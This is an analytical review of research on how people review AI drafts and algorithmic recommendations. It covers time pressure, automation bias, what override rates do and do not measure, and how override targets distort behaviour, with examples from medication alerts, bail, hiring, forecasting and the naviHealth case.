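In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Acceptance of flawed advice was only slightly higher with the timer, at 56% compared with 51%, which could easily be chance. The difference may have been small because people who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. The session lasted twenty minutes, so it can't show how long such a habit lasts. But if the habit carries over to offices, advisers who learn to approve letters in a minute during tax season may keep doing so afterward.

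Experts show a weaker version of the same effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

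The researchers measured reliance by how far the experts moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting the AI's estimate). Reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. At those rates, an expert whose first estimate was 20% and who then saw an AI estimate of 40% would answer about 29.6% without the countdown and about 30.8% with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports nearly the same figures, 0.49 and 0.55, and finds that the experts' confidence hardly changed, but it appears to analyse the same 560 estimates, so it isn't independent confirmation.

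The experts abandoned right answers equally often with and without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert started on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, and crossed to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. The resulting errors averaged 28 percentage points with a countdown and 19 without one. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 widely varying cases in each condition, the difference could well be chance.

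The experts were also slightly more accurate with the AI and a countdown than alone without one, missing the true percentage by an average of 12.2 points rather than 13.6. Time pressure can help if people would otherwise ignore good advice. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes how people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone.

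For client letters, this matters mainly at a firm whose advisers often make good drafts worse. Hurrying those advisers could improve the letters on average, but they would also be less likely to catch a rare error, which is the main reason they review the drafts.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether less time makes people follow a machine more. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow AI suggestions when they had more time to make their final decision. Shortening the time for the first look at the problem had different effects on different tasks.

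Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, point to whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer. Cao's participants answered first. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on predicting students' performance, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were better at moving away from it when it was wrong. In both cases, people in a hurry seem to have stayed closer to whichever answer came first.

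| Experiment | When the advice came | What happened with less time |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | With the question | People accepted 59% of flawed advice, up from 41% |
| Swaroop and colleagues | After a first answer | People accepted 44% of flawed advice, up from 36% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image, weeks after an unaided estimate | Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Rastogi and colleagues, from Mastrianni and colleagues | At the start | People moved less far from wrong predictions |
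| Cao and colleagues | After a first answer | People followed the advice less when the final decision was rushed |

The order explains most of the results in the table, but not those of Swaroop's participants who answered first. They accepted slightly more flawed advice under time pressure, whereas Cao's result suggests they would accept less. Swaroop's timer covered both the first answer and the chance to revise it. People who rush their first answer may trust it less, but they may also have no time to change it if they have to rush the revision too. The increase was also small enough to be due to chance.

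Studies of luggage screening also suggest that the order matters. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found that time pressure made people more likely to miss critical items even with an automated aid. Rieger and Manzey later gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only the people working unaided. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

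In luggage screening, advice that came after the person's own inspection offered some protection. Swaroop's participants were about equally accurate whether the advice came before or after their own attempt, and faster when it came first. The difference may be due to the tasks. A screener who stops looking can miss something plainly visible, while Swaroop's puzzles required a chain of reasoning that participants could skip if the recommendation was good.

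Advice that comes late may also go unread. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 doctors and other clinicians on simulated emergencies with injured children. A countdown left them 30 seconds after the spoken report ended, and recommendations appeared only at the end of the report. In 134 of 408 decisions, the clinician had already answered and moved on by then. Wrong recommendations appeared in 71 of the remaining decisions, and clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two of these. All the cases had a countdown, so the experiment can't show what effect the time limit had.

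Time pressure most consistently led people to accept more wrong advice when they saw the advice before making their own judgment, as an adviser does when reviewing an AI draft.

### Longer deliberation and more wrong answers

People who took longer did no better in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), which suggests that haste isn't the whole problem. The 52 participants, recruited online, diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Johnson told 28 of them that the disease was life-threatening, and they stood to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell too low. The other 24 diagnosed a mild version for a £1.50 bonus with an easier accuracy target.

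The higher-stakes group spent longer on diagnoses made with the AI, but gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. Johnson suggests that the difficulty of the images may have made people doubt their own judgement and defer to the AI under pressure.

Johnson also looked at cases where participants were right before they saw wrong advice. In the lower-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick with their right answer. His estimates suggest no such relation in the higher-stakes group, because the effect of higher stakes almost exactly cancels the pattern seen at lower stakes. Johnson argues that with higher stakes, longer deliberation increasingly went with accepting the wrong advice, but extra time seems only to have stopped helping, with little sign that it did harm. Participants also chose how long to take, and may have spent longest on the images they found hardest.

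People had no reliable way to check the answer in this task. An adviser can check the surrender charge in the schedule, so extra time should help him more. It may help less with the suggestion to switch annuities, since he could think for ten minutes and end up persuading himself that the draft is right.

### One deadline for a whole job

A deadline for a whole job lets people choose where to save time. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 freelance developers who built small web applications using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded the developers' work and had a language model estimate how many steps each person would have needed without AI. By this estimate, AI saved 45% of the steps under the one-hour limit and 31% under the four-hour limit. The one-hour group also reused the AI's output more directly.

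This is partly circular as evidence about time pressure. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as known that people rely on tools more when short of time, and used the experiment to check that their new measure could detect this. It is more useful for a firm to know that other measures failed to detect it. The share of AI-written code that people kept was 15% against 5%, a difference that could be due to chance in a group this small, and ratings of mental effort were almost identical. A firm may therefore be unable to tell from its usage logs or a staff survey that a tight deadline has changed how its advisers work.

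### A long queue

With a queue, unlike a countdown, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on one letter and ten seconds on the next. Each minute is also more valuable because other clients are waiting. In the earlier example, doubling the value of a minute of the adviser's time raises the break-even error rate from 1% to about 2% and cuts the best checking time from 4.6 minutes to 3.2. It may therefore be reasonable to accept some extra errors in order to answer people sooner.

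The best record of a growing review queue comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

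The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. But the typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. It seems that each person could manage a fairly fixed number of thorough reviews, and that the extra changes were approved without comment or left to software.

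An adviser could treat his letters the same way. If he has 80 minutes for forty drafts and spends two minutes on each, he catches 63% of the errors, on the earlier assumptions. He could also spend four minutes on each of twenty drafts and approve the rest unread. That would catch more errors only if those twenty contained more than about 73% of all the errors. He might manage this if the risky letters are easy to recognise, such as those that quote charges, but not if he reads the first twenty.

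The overload at the software company did not obviously increase bad code. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This counts against the idea that thinner review must quickly lead to more failures.

Because reverts miss many defects and maintenance problems, He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. AI reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer looked for, and newer models probably wrote better code, both of which could have kept the figure down. People also still reviewed the AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same person in the same month.

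Faulty software may crash or fail a test, prompting someone to revert the change, but client letters have no such safeguard. A client who is charged $1,200 after a letter promised $1,000 might complain, but one who decides against a withdrawal because of a wrong figure may never find out. An office with no rise in complaints would therefore have weaker evidence than the software company had.

Review seems to have declined well beyond this one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, people were writing 36% as many review comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes with no detected AI use, so most of the decline wasn't specific to AI-assisted code. Either overloaded reviewers or automated reviewers that make the routine comments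 first would explain a fall in both.

### The end of a shift

Fatigue is the least studied of these pressures. A tired adviser may have plenty of time for a letter and still read the same line three times without comparing it with the schedule. In the model, tiredness would raise κ, the average time needed to find an error. If κ rose from two minutes to four, a four-minute check would catch 63% of errors instead of 86%, with no change in the logged timestamps.

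Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, studied how people short of sleep work with automated aids. This is related, but losing a night's sleep isn't the same as reading drafts for seven hours. The countdown experiments are too short to show the effects of a long day of review, as Swaroop's participants worked for only twenty minutes. No published study appears to have followed people through a full shift of reviewing AI drafts with known errors in them.

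Ordinary office records could easily mislead a researcher about how fatigue affects review. Advisers who approve drafts faster at five in the afternoon than at ten in the morning may be tired, but they may also have a longer queue or have left the easy letters until last. To isolate fatigue, the researcher would have to give advisers equally difficult drafts at different hours, with the same number waiting each time.

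## What does an override rate measure?

An override rate counts both corrected errors and changes to letters that had nothing wrong with them. A firm's logs show the rate but not whether each override was right, so a manager who takes a high rate as proof that advisers are reading carefully, or that the drafts are poor, could be wrong.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Overrides come from both flawed and sound drafts. Reviewers correct a share d of the flawed drafts, which make up q of the total, and override a share f of the sound ones. The override rate is therefore:

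O = qd + (1 − q)f

For the moment, this treats every override of a flawed draft as a successful correction.

If two teams of advisers each review 1,000 letters from a system that makes an error in 5% of them, each team has 50 flawed letters and 950 sound ones.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed letters corrected, of 50 | 40 (d = 80%) | 5 (d = 10%) |
| Sound letters changed, of 950 | 20 (f = 2.1%) | 55 (f = 5.8%) |
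| Override rate (O) | 6% | 6% |
| Override accuracy | 67% | 8% |
| Letters sent with an error | 10 (1%) | 45 (4.5%) |

Both teams override 60 letters, but team B sends out more than four times as many errors. Its advisers spend most of their effort changing sound letters. A manager who sees only the 6% override rate can't detect either problem.

The two teams differ in override accuracy, the share of overrides that corrected a real error. Calculating it requires rechecking only the 60 letters that advisers overrode. An adviser who chose letters to override at random would pick a flawed one 5% of the time, so team B's 8% is barely better than chance.

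Override accuracy also leaves out the errors that advisers didn't correct. A third team could make 60 overrides, 40 of them corrections, with a much worse system that produced 200 flawed letters. Its override accuracy would match team A's, but 160 flawed letters would reach clients instead of 10. The firm could find those only by checking letters that the advisers had approved.

### What the rate can rule out

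Reviewers can't correct more letters than they override, so if the override rate is 2%, they corrected errors in at most 2% of letters. A firm with a separate estimate of how many drafts are flawed can use this limit to bound how many errors reviewers missed. If 5% of drafts are flawed, at least 3% of letters go out with an error, and the detection rate is at most 40%, even if every override was a correction. In general, if O is the override rate and q is the share of drafts that are flawed, the share of letters sent with an error is at least q − O, and the detection rate d is at most O/q.

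A low override rate can therefore prove that reviewers are missing errors if the firm knows that more drafts are flawed than reviewers override, but a high rate can't prove that they are catching them. Teams A and B each override 6% of letters, which is more than the share of drafts that are flawed, so the rate alone is consistent with catching every error or none.

The override rate rules out very little without an estimate of q. A rate of 2% could come from a system that rarely makes mistakes, or from one that often makes mistakes but whose drafts reviewers seldom read.

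### Why a rate falls

The firm in the first example had an override rate of 10.5%. If the rate is 6% a year later, any of these changes could explain it:

| What changed | q | d | f | O | Letters sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 4% |
| Better drafts | 1.8% | 60% | 5% | 6% | 0.7% |
| No more changes to sound letters | 10% | 60% | 0% | 6% | 4% |
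| Less checking | 10% | 33% | 3% | 6% | 6.7% |
| Better drafts and less checking | 5% | 40% | 4.2% | 6% | 3% |

Clients could now be getting less than a fifth as many flawed letters as before, or two thirds more. The combination in the last row seems the most likely in practice, because people tend to check less as errors become rarer. But the override rate alone gives no reason to prefer it.

The override rate is also an unreliable warning that drafts are getting worse, because it rises noticeably only if reviewers were already catching errors. Rearranging the equation as O = f + q(d − f) shows that the override rate responds to the draft error rate only as far as reviewers treat flawed drafts differently from sound ones. If the share of flawed drafts doubles from 5% to 10%, team A's override rate rises from 6% to about 10%, which somebody would probably notice. Team B's rises only from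 6.0% to 6.2%, although team B is the one that needs the warning.

Something similar happened with a tool that advised government officers whether to detain or release people. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, so it recommended detention much more often. Despite this drastic change, officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release. Whether the new recommendations were mistaken depends partly on what one thinks the policy should have been.

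Override rates can also fall when the system hasn't changed. Some American bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide whether to release a defendant awaiting trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow its advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. The share of defendants who missed court or committed new offences hardly changed, so the extra agreement apparently did not improve accuracy.

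Reviewers may agree with a draft partly to avoid blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examines bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much a judge risks by making certain decisions, presumably because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if things go wrong. An adviser who isn't sure about a sentence in a draft might leave it in for the same reason, and the log would show only that he approved the letter.

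### Edits that leave the error in

Reviewers often override a flawed draft without fixing the error. In Biro's experiment, physicians sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited, but they missed the error in about two thirds of all the flawed drafts. So they edited roughly 22–32% of the flawed drafts and still left the error in. Counting every edit as a correction would suggest that the physicians fixed more than half of the errors, when they fixed about a third.

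The equation therefore needs another variable, t, the share of flawed drafts that reviewers override, whether or not they remove the error. Then O = qt + (1 − q)f, and the share of letters sent with their original error is still q(1 − d). The earlier limits still hold because d can't be larger than t.

Suppose a team handles its 50 flawed letters roughly as the physicians did, changing 30 and correcting 17. If it also changes 30 sound letters, its override rate is 6%, the same as the other teams'. A manager who assumed that all 30 changes to flawed letters corrected them would calculate an override accuracy of 50% and expect 20 flawed letters to go out. The actual accuracy is 28%, and 33 flawed letters go out, plus any sound letters in which advisers introduce new mistakes.

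Edits to tone can distort the rate even more if the firm counts them. For example, if advisers change the substance of 60 letters in every 1,000 and only the greeting in another 300, the software reports an edit rate of 36%. If the advisers then become careless and make half as many substantive changes, the rate falls to 33%, which looks like ordinary variation.

Measuring the size of each edit doesn't solve this, as the Groningen exchange about norovirus showed. In the annuity letter, an adviser can correct the charge by changing two characters, while adding "I hope the flat hunt is going well" takes more than thirty.

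The equation also gives every error the same weight. Suppose 40 of the 50 flawed letters have the wrong meeting date, which costs $5 to correct, and 10 have the wrong surrender charge, which costs $200. Reviewers who fix only the 40 dates have a detection rate of 80% but leave errors that cost $2,000 to correct, while reviewers who fix only the 10 charges have a detection rate of 20% and leave errors that cost $200. A firm that ranked the two groups by override rate or detection rate would put the wrong one first.

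An override rate also depends on how unused drafts are counted. In most hospital pilots, staff started from fewer than two in five drafts. If staff use 200 of 1,000 drafts and change the substance of 60, the override rate could be 30% of the drafts used, 6% of all drafts, or 86% if each ignored draft counts as a rejection. But ignoring a draft isn't much evidence that someone found an error in it. Dartmouth reports that physicians may spend longer editing an AI reply than writing one themselves, so a busy physician has good reason to skip even a decent draft.

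### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Researchers don't seem to have measured override accuracy for AI-drafted client letters in live use, but they have studied it for other kinds of machine output, most extensively for medication alerts. Hospital software shows these warnings when a doctor orders a drug at an unusual dose or for a patient who may be allergic to it. The doctor overrides the alert by going ahead with the order.

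Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, give enough detail to fill in nearly every term of the equation. They took 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and decided whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

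| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor followed it | Response unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

If an irrelevant alert counts as flawed output, q is 93%, and the doctors rightly overrode 96% of the flawed alerts. Of their 355 overrides, 340 were justified, an override accuracy of 96%, but a doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would have scored 93%. The doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that deserved attention, a false override rate of 54%. False overrides are the dangerous errors here, because each one discards a good warning.

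These figures are less reliable than they look in the table. The three reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and agreed less about the doctors' responses. Park and colleagues also chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors overrode often, so the sample doesn't represent all alerts.

The study also shows how much a rate can depend on the log. In an earlier study at the same hospital, the researchers counted an alert as followed if the doctor dropped the order, and got an override rate of 61.9%. This time they read the records and found that doctors often re-entered the same prescription later. When they counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, the rate was 92.9%. The choice of alerts and a new alert database may explain part of the increase. But the log had listed 182 alerts in the sample as followed, and at least 155 of those were overrides. An adviser could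 similarly discard a draft and type the same 5% charge into his own letter.

When an alert appears, the doctor has already decided what to order, and ignoring the alert takes no effort at this hospital because alerts are lines of text that need no reply. With a draft letter, the easiest option is to approve it. Inattention therefore raises the override rate for alerts and lowers it for letters, so a 93% rate for alerts and a 6% rate for letters could both result from inattention.

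Results from other hospitals vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that the studies' reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and the range was wider for some types of alert. All five studies that examined patient harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

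Two of the studies closely resemble the example of teams A and B. In both, doctors overrode about 60% of warnings that two drugs might interact. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. In the other study, by Nanji and colleagues, the figure was 12%. The doctors may not have differed that much, because each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override, and Nanji's team may have used stricter ones.

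The 158 inappropriate overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also differed in severity. In 45 cases, the drug combination risked a sharp fall in blood pressure. In 10, the main danger was that one or both drugs would work less well. In 218 of the 496 overrides, the doctor said they would monitor the patient as recommended. That may be a good reason to override, but only if the monitoring took place.

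### Does overriding more often mean overriding better?

Evidence from other tasks suggests that comparing individual advisers' override rates would be a poor way for a firm to find its best reviewers.

One comparison comes from alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered 4,120 of these alerts, and prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. Reviewers examined 289 of the overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. The 25 most frequent overriders overrode 95% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% for a group of less frequent overriders. The frequent overriders' decisions to override were slightly less likely to be appropriate, but the difference was small, so the safest reading is that they were no better at judging when to override.

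The most careful evidence comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

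Those overrides are hard to judge because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if free. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Their cases show roughly how often defendants in that group would miss court or reoffend, including those whom stricter judges would have detained. The researchers could then estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

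They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, since a judge may override a recommendation simply because she prefers to release more people. If she released people in the algorithm's order, she would match its results exactly. Any gap therefore reflects how well she predicts misconduct rather than how lenient she is.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate that this rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, so on average the judges were detaining the wrong people.

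The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but they overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did for defendants with similar scores. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a particularly good sign of risk. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

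An adviser also has information the machine doesn't, such as a client's account of her husband's illness, and the bail results suggest that using such information can improve decisions or just add noise. The comparison with bail fits the advice in a letter better than the figures, because the adviser can look up a figure such as the surrender charge, whereas a bail decision requires predicting whether a defendant will come back to court.

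In hiring, managers who overrode a test's recommendations more often got worse results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for a simple service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could follow or ignore the rating. The data cover 445 managers and 91,319 people hired after the firms introduced the test.

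A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. The researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies. For example, if a manager with five green and five yellow applicants hires one of each, hiring the yellow applicant counts as four exceptions because four greens remain unhired. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so the exception rate is 40%. The average rate across the firms was 22%.

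Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed in the job for about 6–7% less time. Length of stay matters to these firms because the typical worker left after about three months and spent the first weeks in paid training. There was no sign that exceptions made up for the shorter stays by bringing in more productive workers.

A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job there in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also seemed to stay 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

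The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been green applicants declining an offer. The results held up when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where such cases should be less common. They also warn that managers may have more useful private knowledge in skilled jobs. An adviser writing to a long-standing client probably has such knowledge.

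Their way of calculating the rate would improve a comparison between advisers because it accounts for the choices each manager faced, which a raw override rate doesn't. An adviser whose clients have complicated contracts will probably receive more flawed drafts, so he ought to override more. Raw rates could make him look fussier than an equally good colleague who handles simple requests.

### Small changes and large ones

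Sales forecasting has an advantage over bail and hiring as a test of overrides, because the actual sales always become known. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain, where staff could adjust their software's forecasts. On average, they adjusted 75%. The share was 91% at a food manufacturer but about 8% at a retailer, whose four forecasters handled over 26,000 forecasts each week.

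Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. This modest gain was the net effect of some very good changes and many bad ones. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, over a third of which went in the wrong direction and so made the forecast worse. If the staff had made only their downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

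In a later analysis of the data, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often damaged it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take courage, so people make them only when they know something important, such as an upcoming sales promotion. Staff seemed to make some of the small changes to show that they were doing their job.

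This finding about size doesn't apply directly to letters, where a small change can be the most important one, as when an adviser replaces a 5 with a 6. A small change to a forecast can't do much good because it barely moves the number. The finding about motive probably carries over better, since an adviser can also change a few words of a letter just to have contributed something.

The retailer's results show how an audit can misjudge overrides. When forecasters there adjusted a forecast upward, they were often estimating how much stock would keep the shelves from running empty, which is more than expected sales. The researchers scored these adjustments as sales forecasts, and by that measure they more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. An auditor could make the same mistake with the Groningen doctor, who may have changed three weeks to four just to leave a margin.

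*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that forecasters' adjustments to software forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. It found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

Forecasters can find out whether an override was right, because the sales figures arrive a month or two later. Most client letters have no such later check. If one adviser changes a wrong 5% to the correct 6%, and another changes a correct 6% to 5%, the log will record one override for each.

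## What happens when an override rate becomes a target?

A firm that logs overrides may use the override rate to manage its advisers. It can set a minimum, on the theory that anyone who reads drafts properly will change some of them, or a maximum, to stop advisers from making needless changes to good drafts or giving clients inconsistent answers. Both targets are risky because an adviser can usually meet them without catching more errors. The firm can instead set no target and look more closely at any team whose rate is near zero or changes suddenly. This is more useful, provided the firm has some other way of knowing how many drafts are flawed.

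### A minimum number of changes

Suppose the brokerage tells its advisers to override at least 6% of drafts. One adviser normally sees 50 flawed letters in every 1,000. He corrects 20 of them and changes the substance of 10 sound ones, so his rate is 3%. To meet the quota, he needs 30 more overrides per 1,000 letters, and he has several ways to get them:

| How he meets the quota | Errors corrected, of 50 | Override rate | Override accuracy | Letters sent with an error |
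|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quota | 20 (d = 40%) | 3% | 67% | 30 |
| Rewords a sentence in 30 sound letters | 20 (d = 40%) | 6% | 33% | 30 |
| Rejects 30 sound letters and rewrites them, with a new mistake in one of every ten | 20 (d = 40%) | 6% | 33% | 33 |
| Finds the other 30 errors | 50 (d = 100%) | 6% | 83% | 0 |

The firm wants the result in the last row, which takes by far the most work. Rewording a sentence takes seconds, but a log that counts changed text records it the same way as correcting a surrender charge.

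An override quota can be impossible to meet honestly. If the drafting system improves until only 2% of drafts are flawed, even a perfect adviser can make only 20 real corrections in 1,000 letters. To meet a 6% quota, the adviser would also have to change 40 letters that had nothing wrong with them. The firm would have to lower the quota as the drafts improved, which would require knowing how many were flawed.

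A minimum override rate might still help with an adviser who approves every letter unread, because he would have to open some of them. If the drafts contained obvious mistakes, correcting those might be the quickest way to meet the minimum. He would then have no reason to look for mistakes that are harder to spot.

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to move it, which economists call Goodhart's law. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe Polish job centres, which could earn extra money for staff bonuses by scoring well on efficiency. One manager told employees to offer training to the people most likely to find work afterwards, and called this "picking raisins". Choosing those people raises the score even if the training makes no difference to them.

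### Overriding more when somebody will look

Even without a quota, people may treat machine advice differently if they know somebody will see how often they follow it. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested this with 220 people in the United States. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and oven. After each answer, the participant saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. Almog told everyone, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time, though it might miss some easy images. He paid them $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was right. Agreeing or disagreeing with the AI did not in itself affect their pay.

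All participants knew the session would end with a short video call in which Almog would tell them whether they had won the bonus. Half also knew he would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The instructions didn't suggest that a high or low figure was better.

The people expecting a review followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than the other group, which followed it in 44% of rounds. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they kept their own answer about 28% of the time, compared with 21% in the other group. Their final accuracy was lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, and the people expecting a review spent no longer deciding whether to switch, so the extra overrides apparently didn't come from extra thought.

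Almog also estimated how bad those overrides were. People rejected advice in an extra 4.5% of rounds and lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, so each extra rejection cut the chance of a right answer by 60 percentage points. If the AI was right 85% of the time, the answers people kept instead were right only about 25% of the time. The real figure was probably lower, because the AI must have been right less often in the rounds where it disagreed with people than in the rest. The totals suggest it was right in about three quarters of those rounds, which would mean the participants' own answers were right around 15% of the time.

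Some participants seem to have known that they were using the AI badly. In the reviewed group, 38 of 110 strongly agreed that they had made good use of it, compared with 55 of 110 in the other group. More of the reviewed group also felt uncomfortable about the call (42, compared with 27).

The drop in accuracy is statistically significant but imprecisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval from about half a point to five points. In an exploratory breakdown, the effect appeared mainly among non-white participants, while white participants hardly changed their behaviour. The subgroups were small, so that difference may not hold up. If it does, publishing advisers' override rates could worsen some advisers' decisions more than others'.

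An adviser can also settle the question by opening the schedule, which somebody judging a blurred picture can't do. In an office where managers have just bought an expensive drafting system, advisers could instead feel pressure to accept its letters, since rejecting them repeatedly may look like resistance to change. Almog accepts that concern for appearances could push people in either direction. But his experiment shows that a rise in overrides after managers start watching the rate needn't mean that people are checking more carefully.

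### A maximum distance from the algorithm

The best-known case of a maximum target comes from American health insurance, where staff decided on care rather than approving letters. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, managed nursing-home rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay. In 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated how staff used those estimates.

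According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, internal documents that STAT obtained show that the company told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, then narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that the target made no allowance for differences in patients' health. Even when employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

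There is more dispute about how strictly the company enforced the target. According to STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, employees had to keep almost exactly to the algorithm's predictions or risk losing their jobs. UnitedHealth and naviHealth had repeatedly told the reporters that the algorithm was only a guide. A naviHealth spokesperson said the company based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan.

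A margin of 1% leaves very little room for judgement. For one patient in STAT's reporting, the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, 1% of which is about four hours. A naviHealth medical director cited that prediction in asserting that she had recovered enough to lose her coverage. STAT's prize entry describes an "overall target", so the company may have measured the margin across many patients. But a case manager with 100 such patients could still have given them only about 17 extra days in total, unless others left earlier than predicted.

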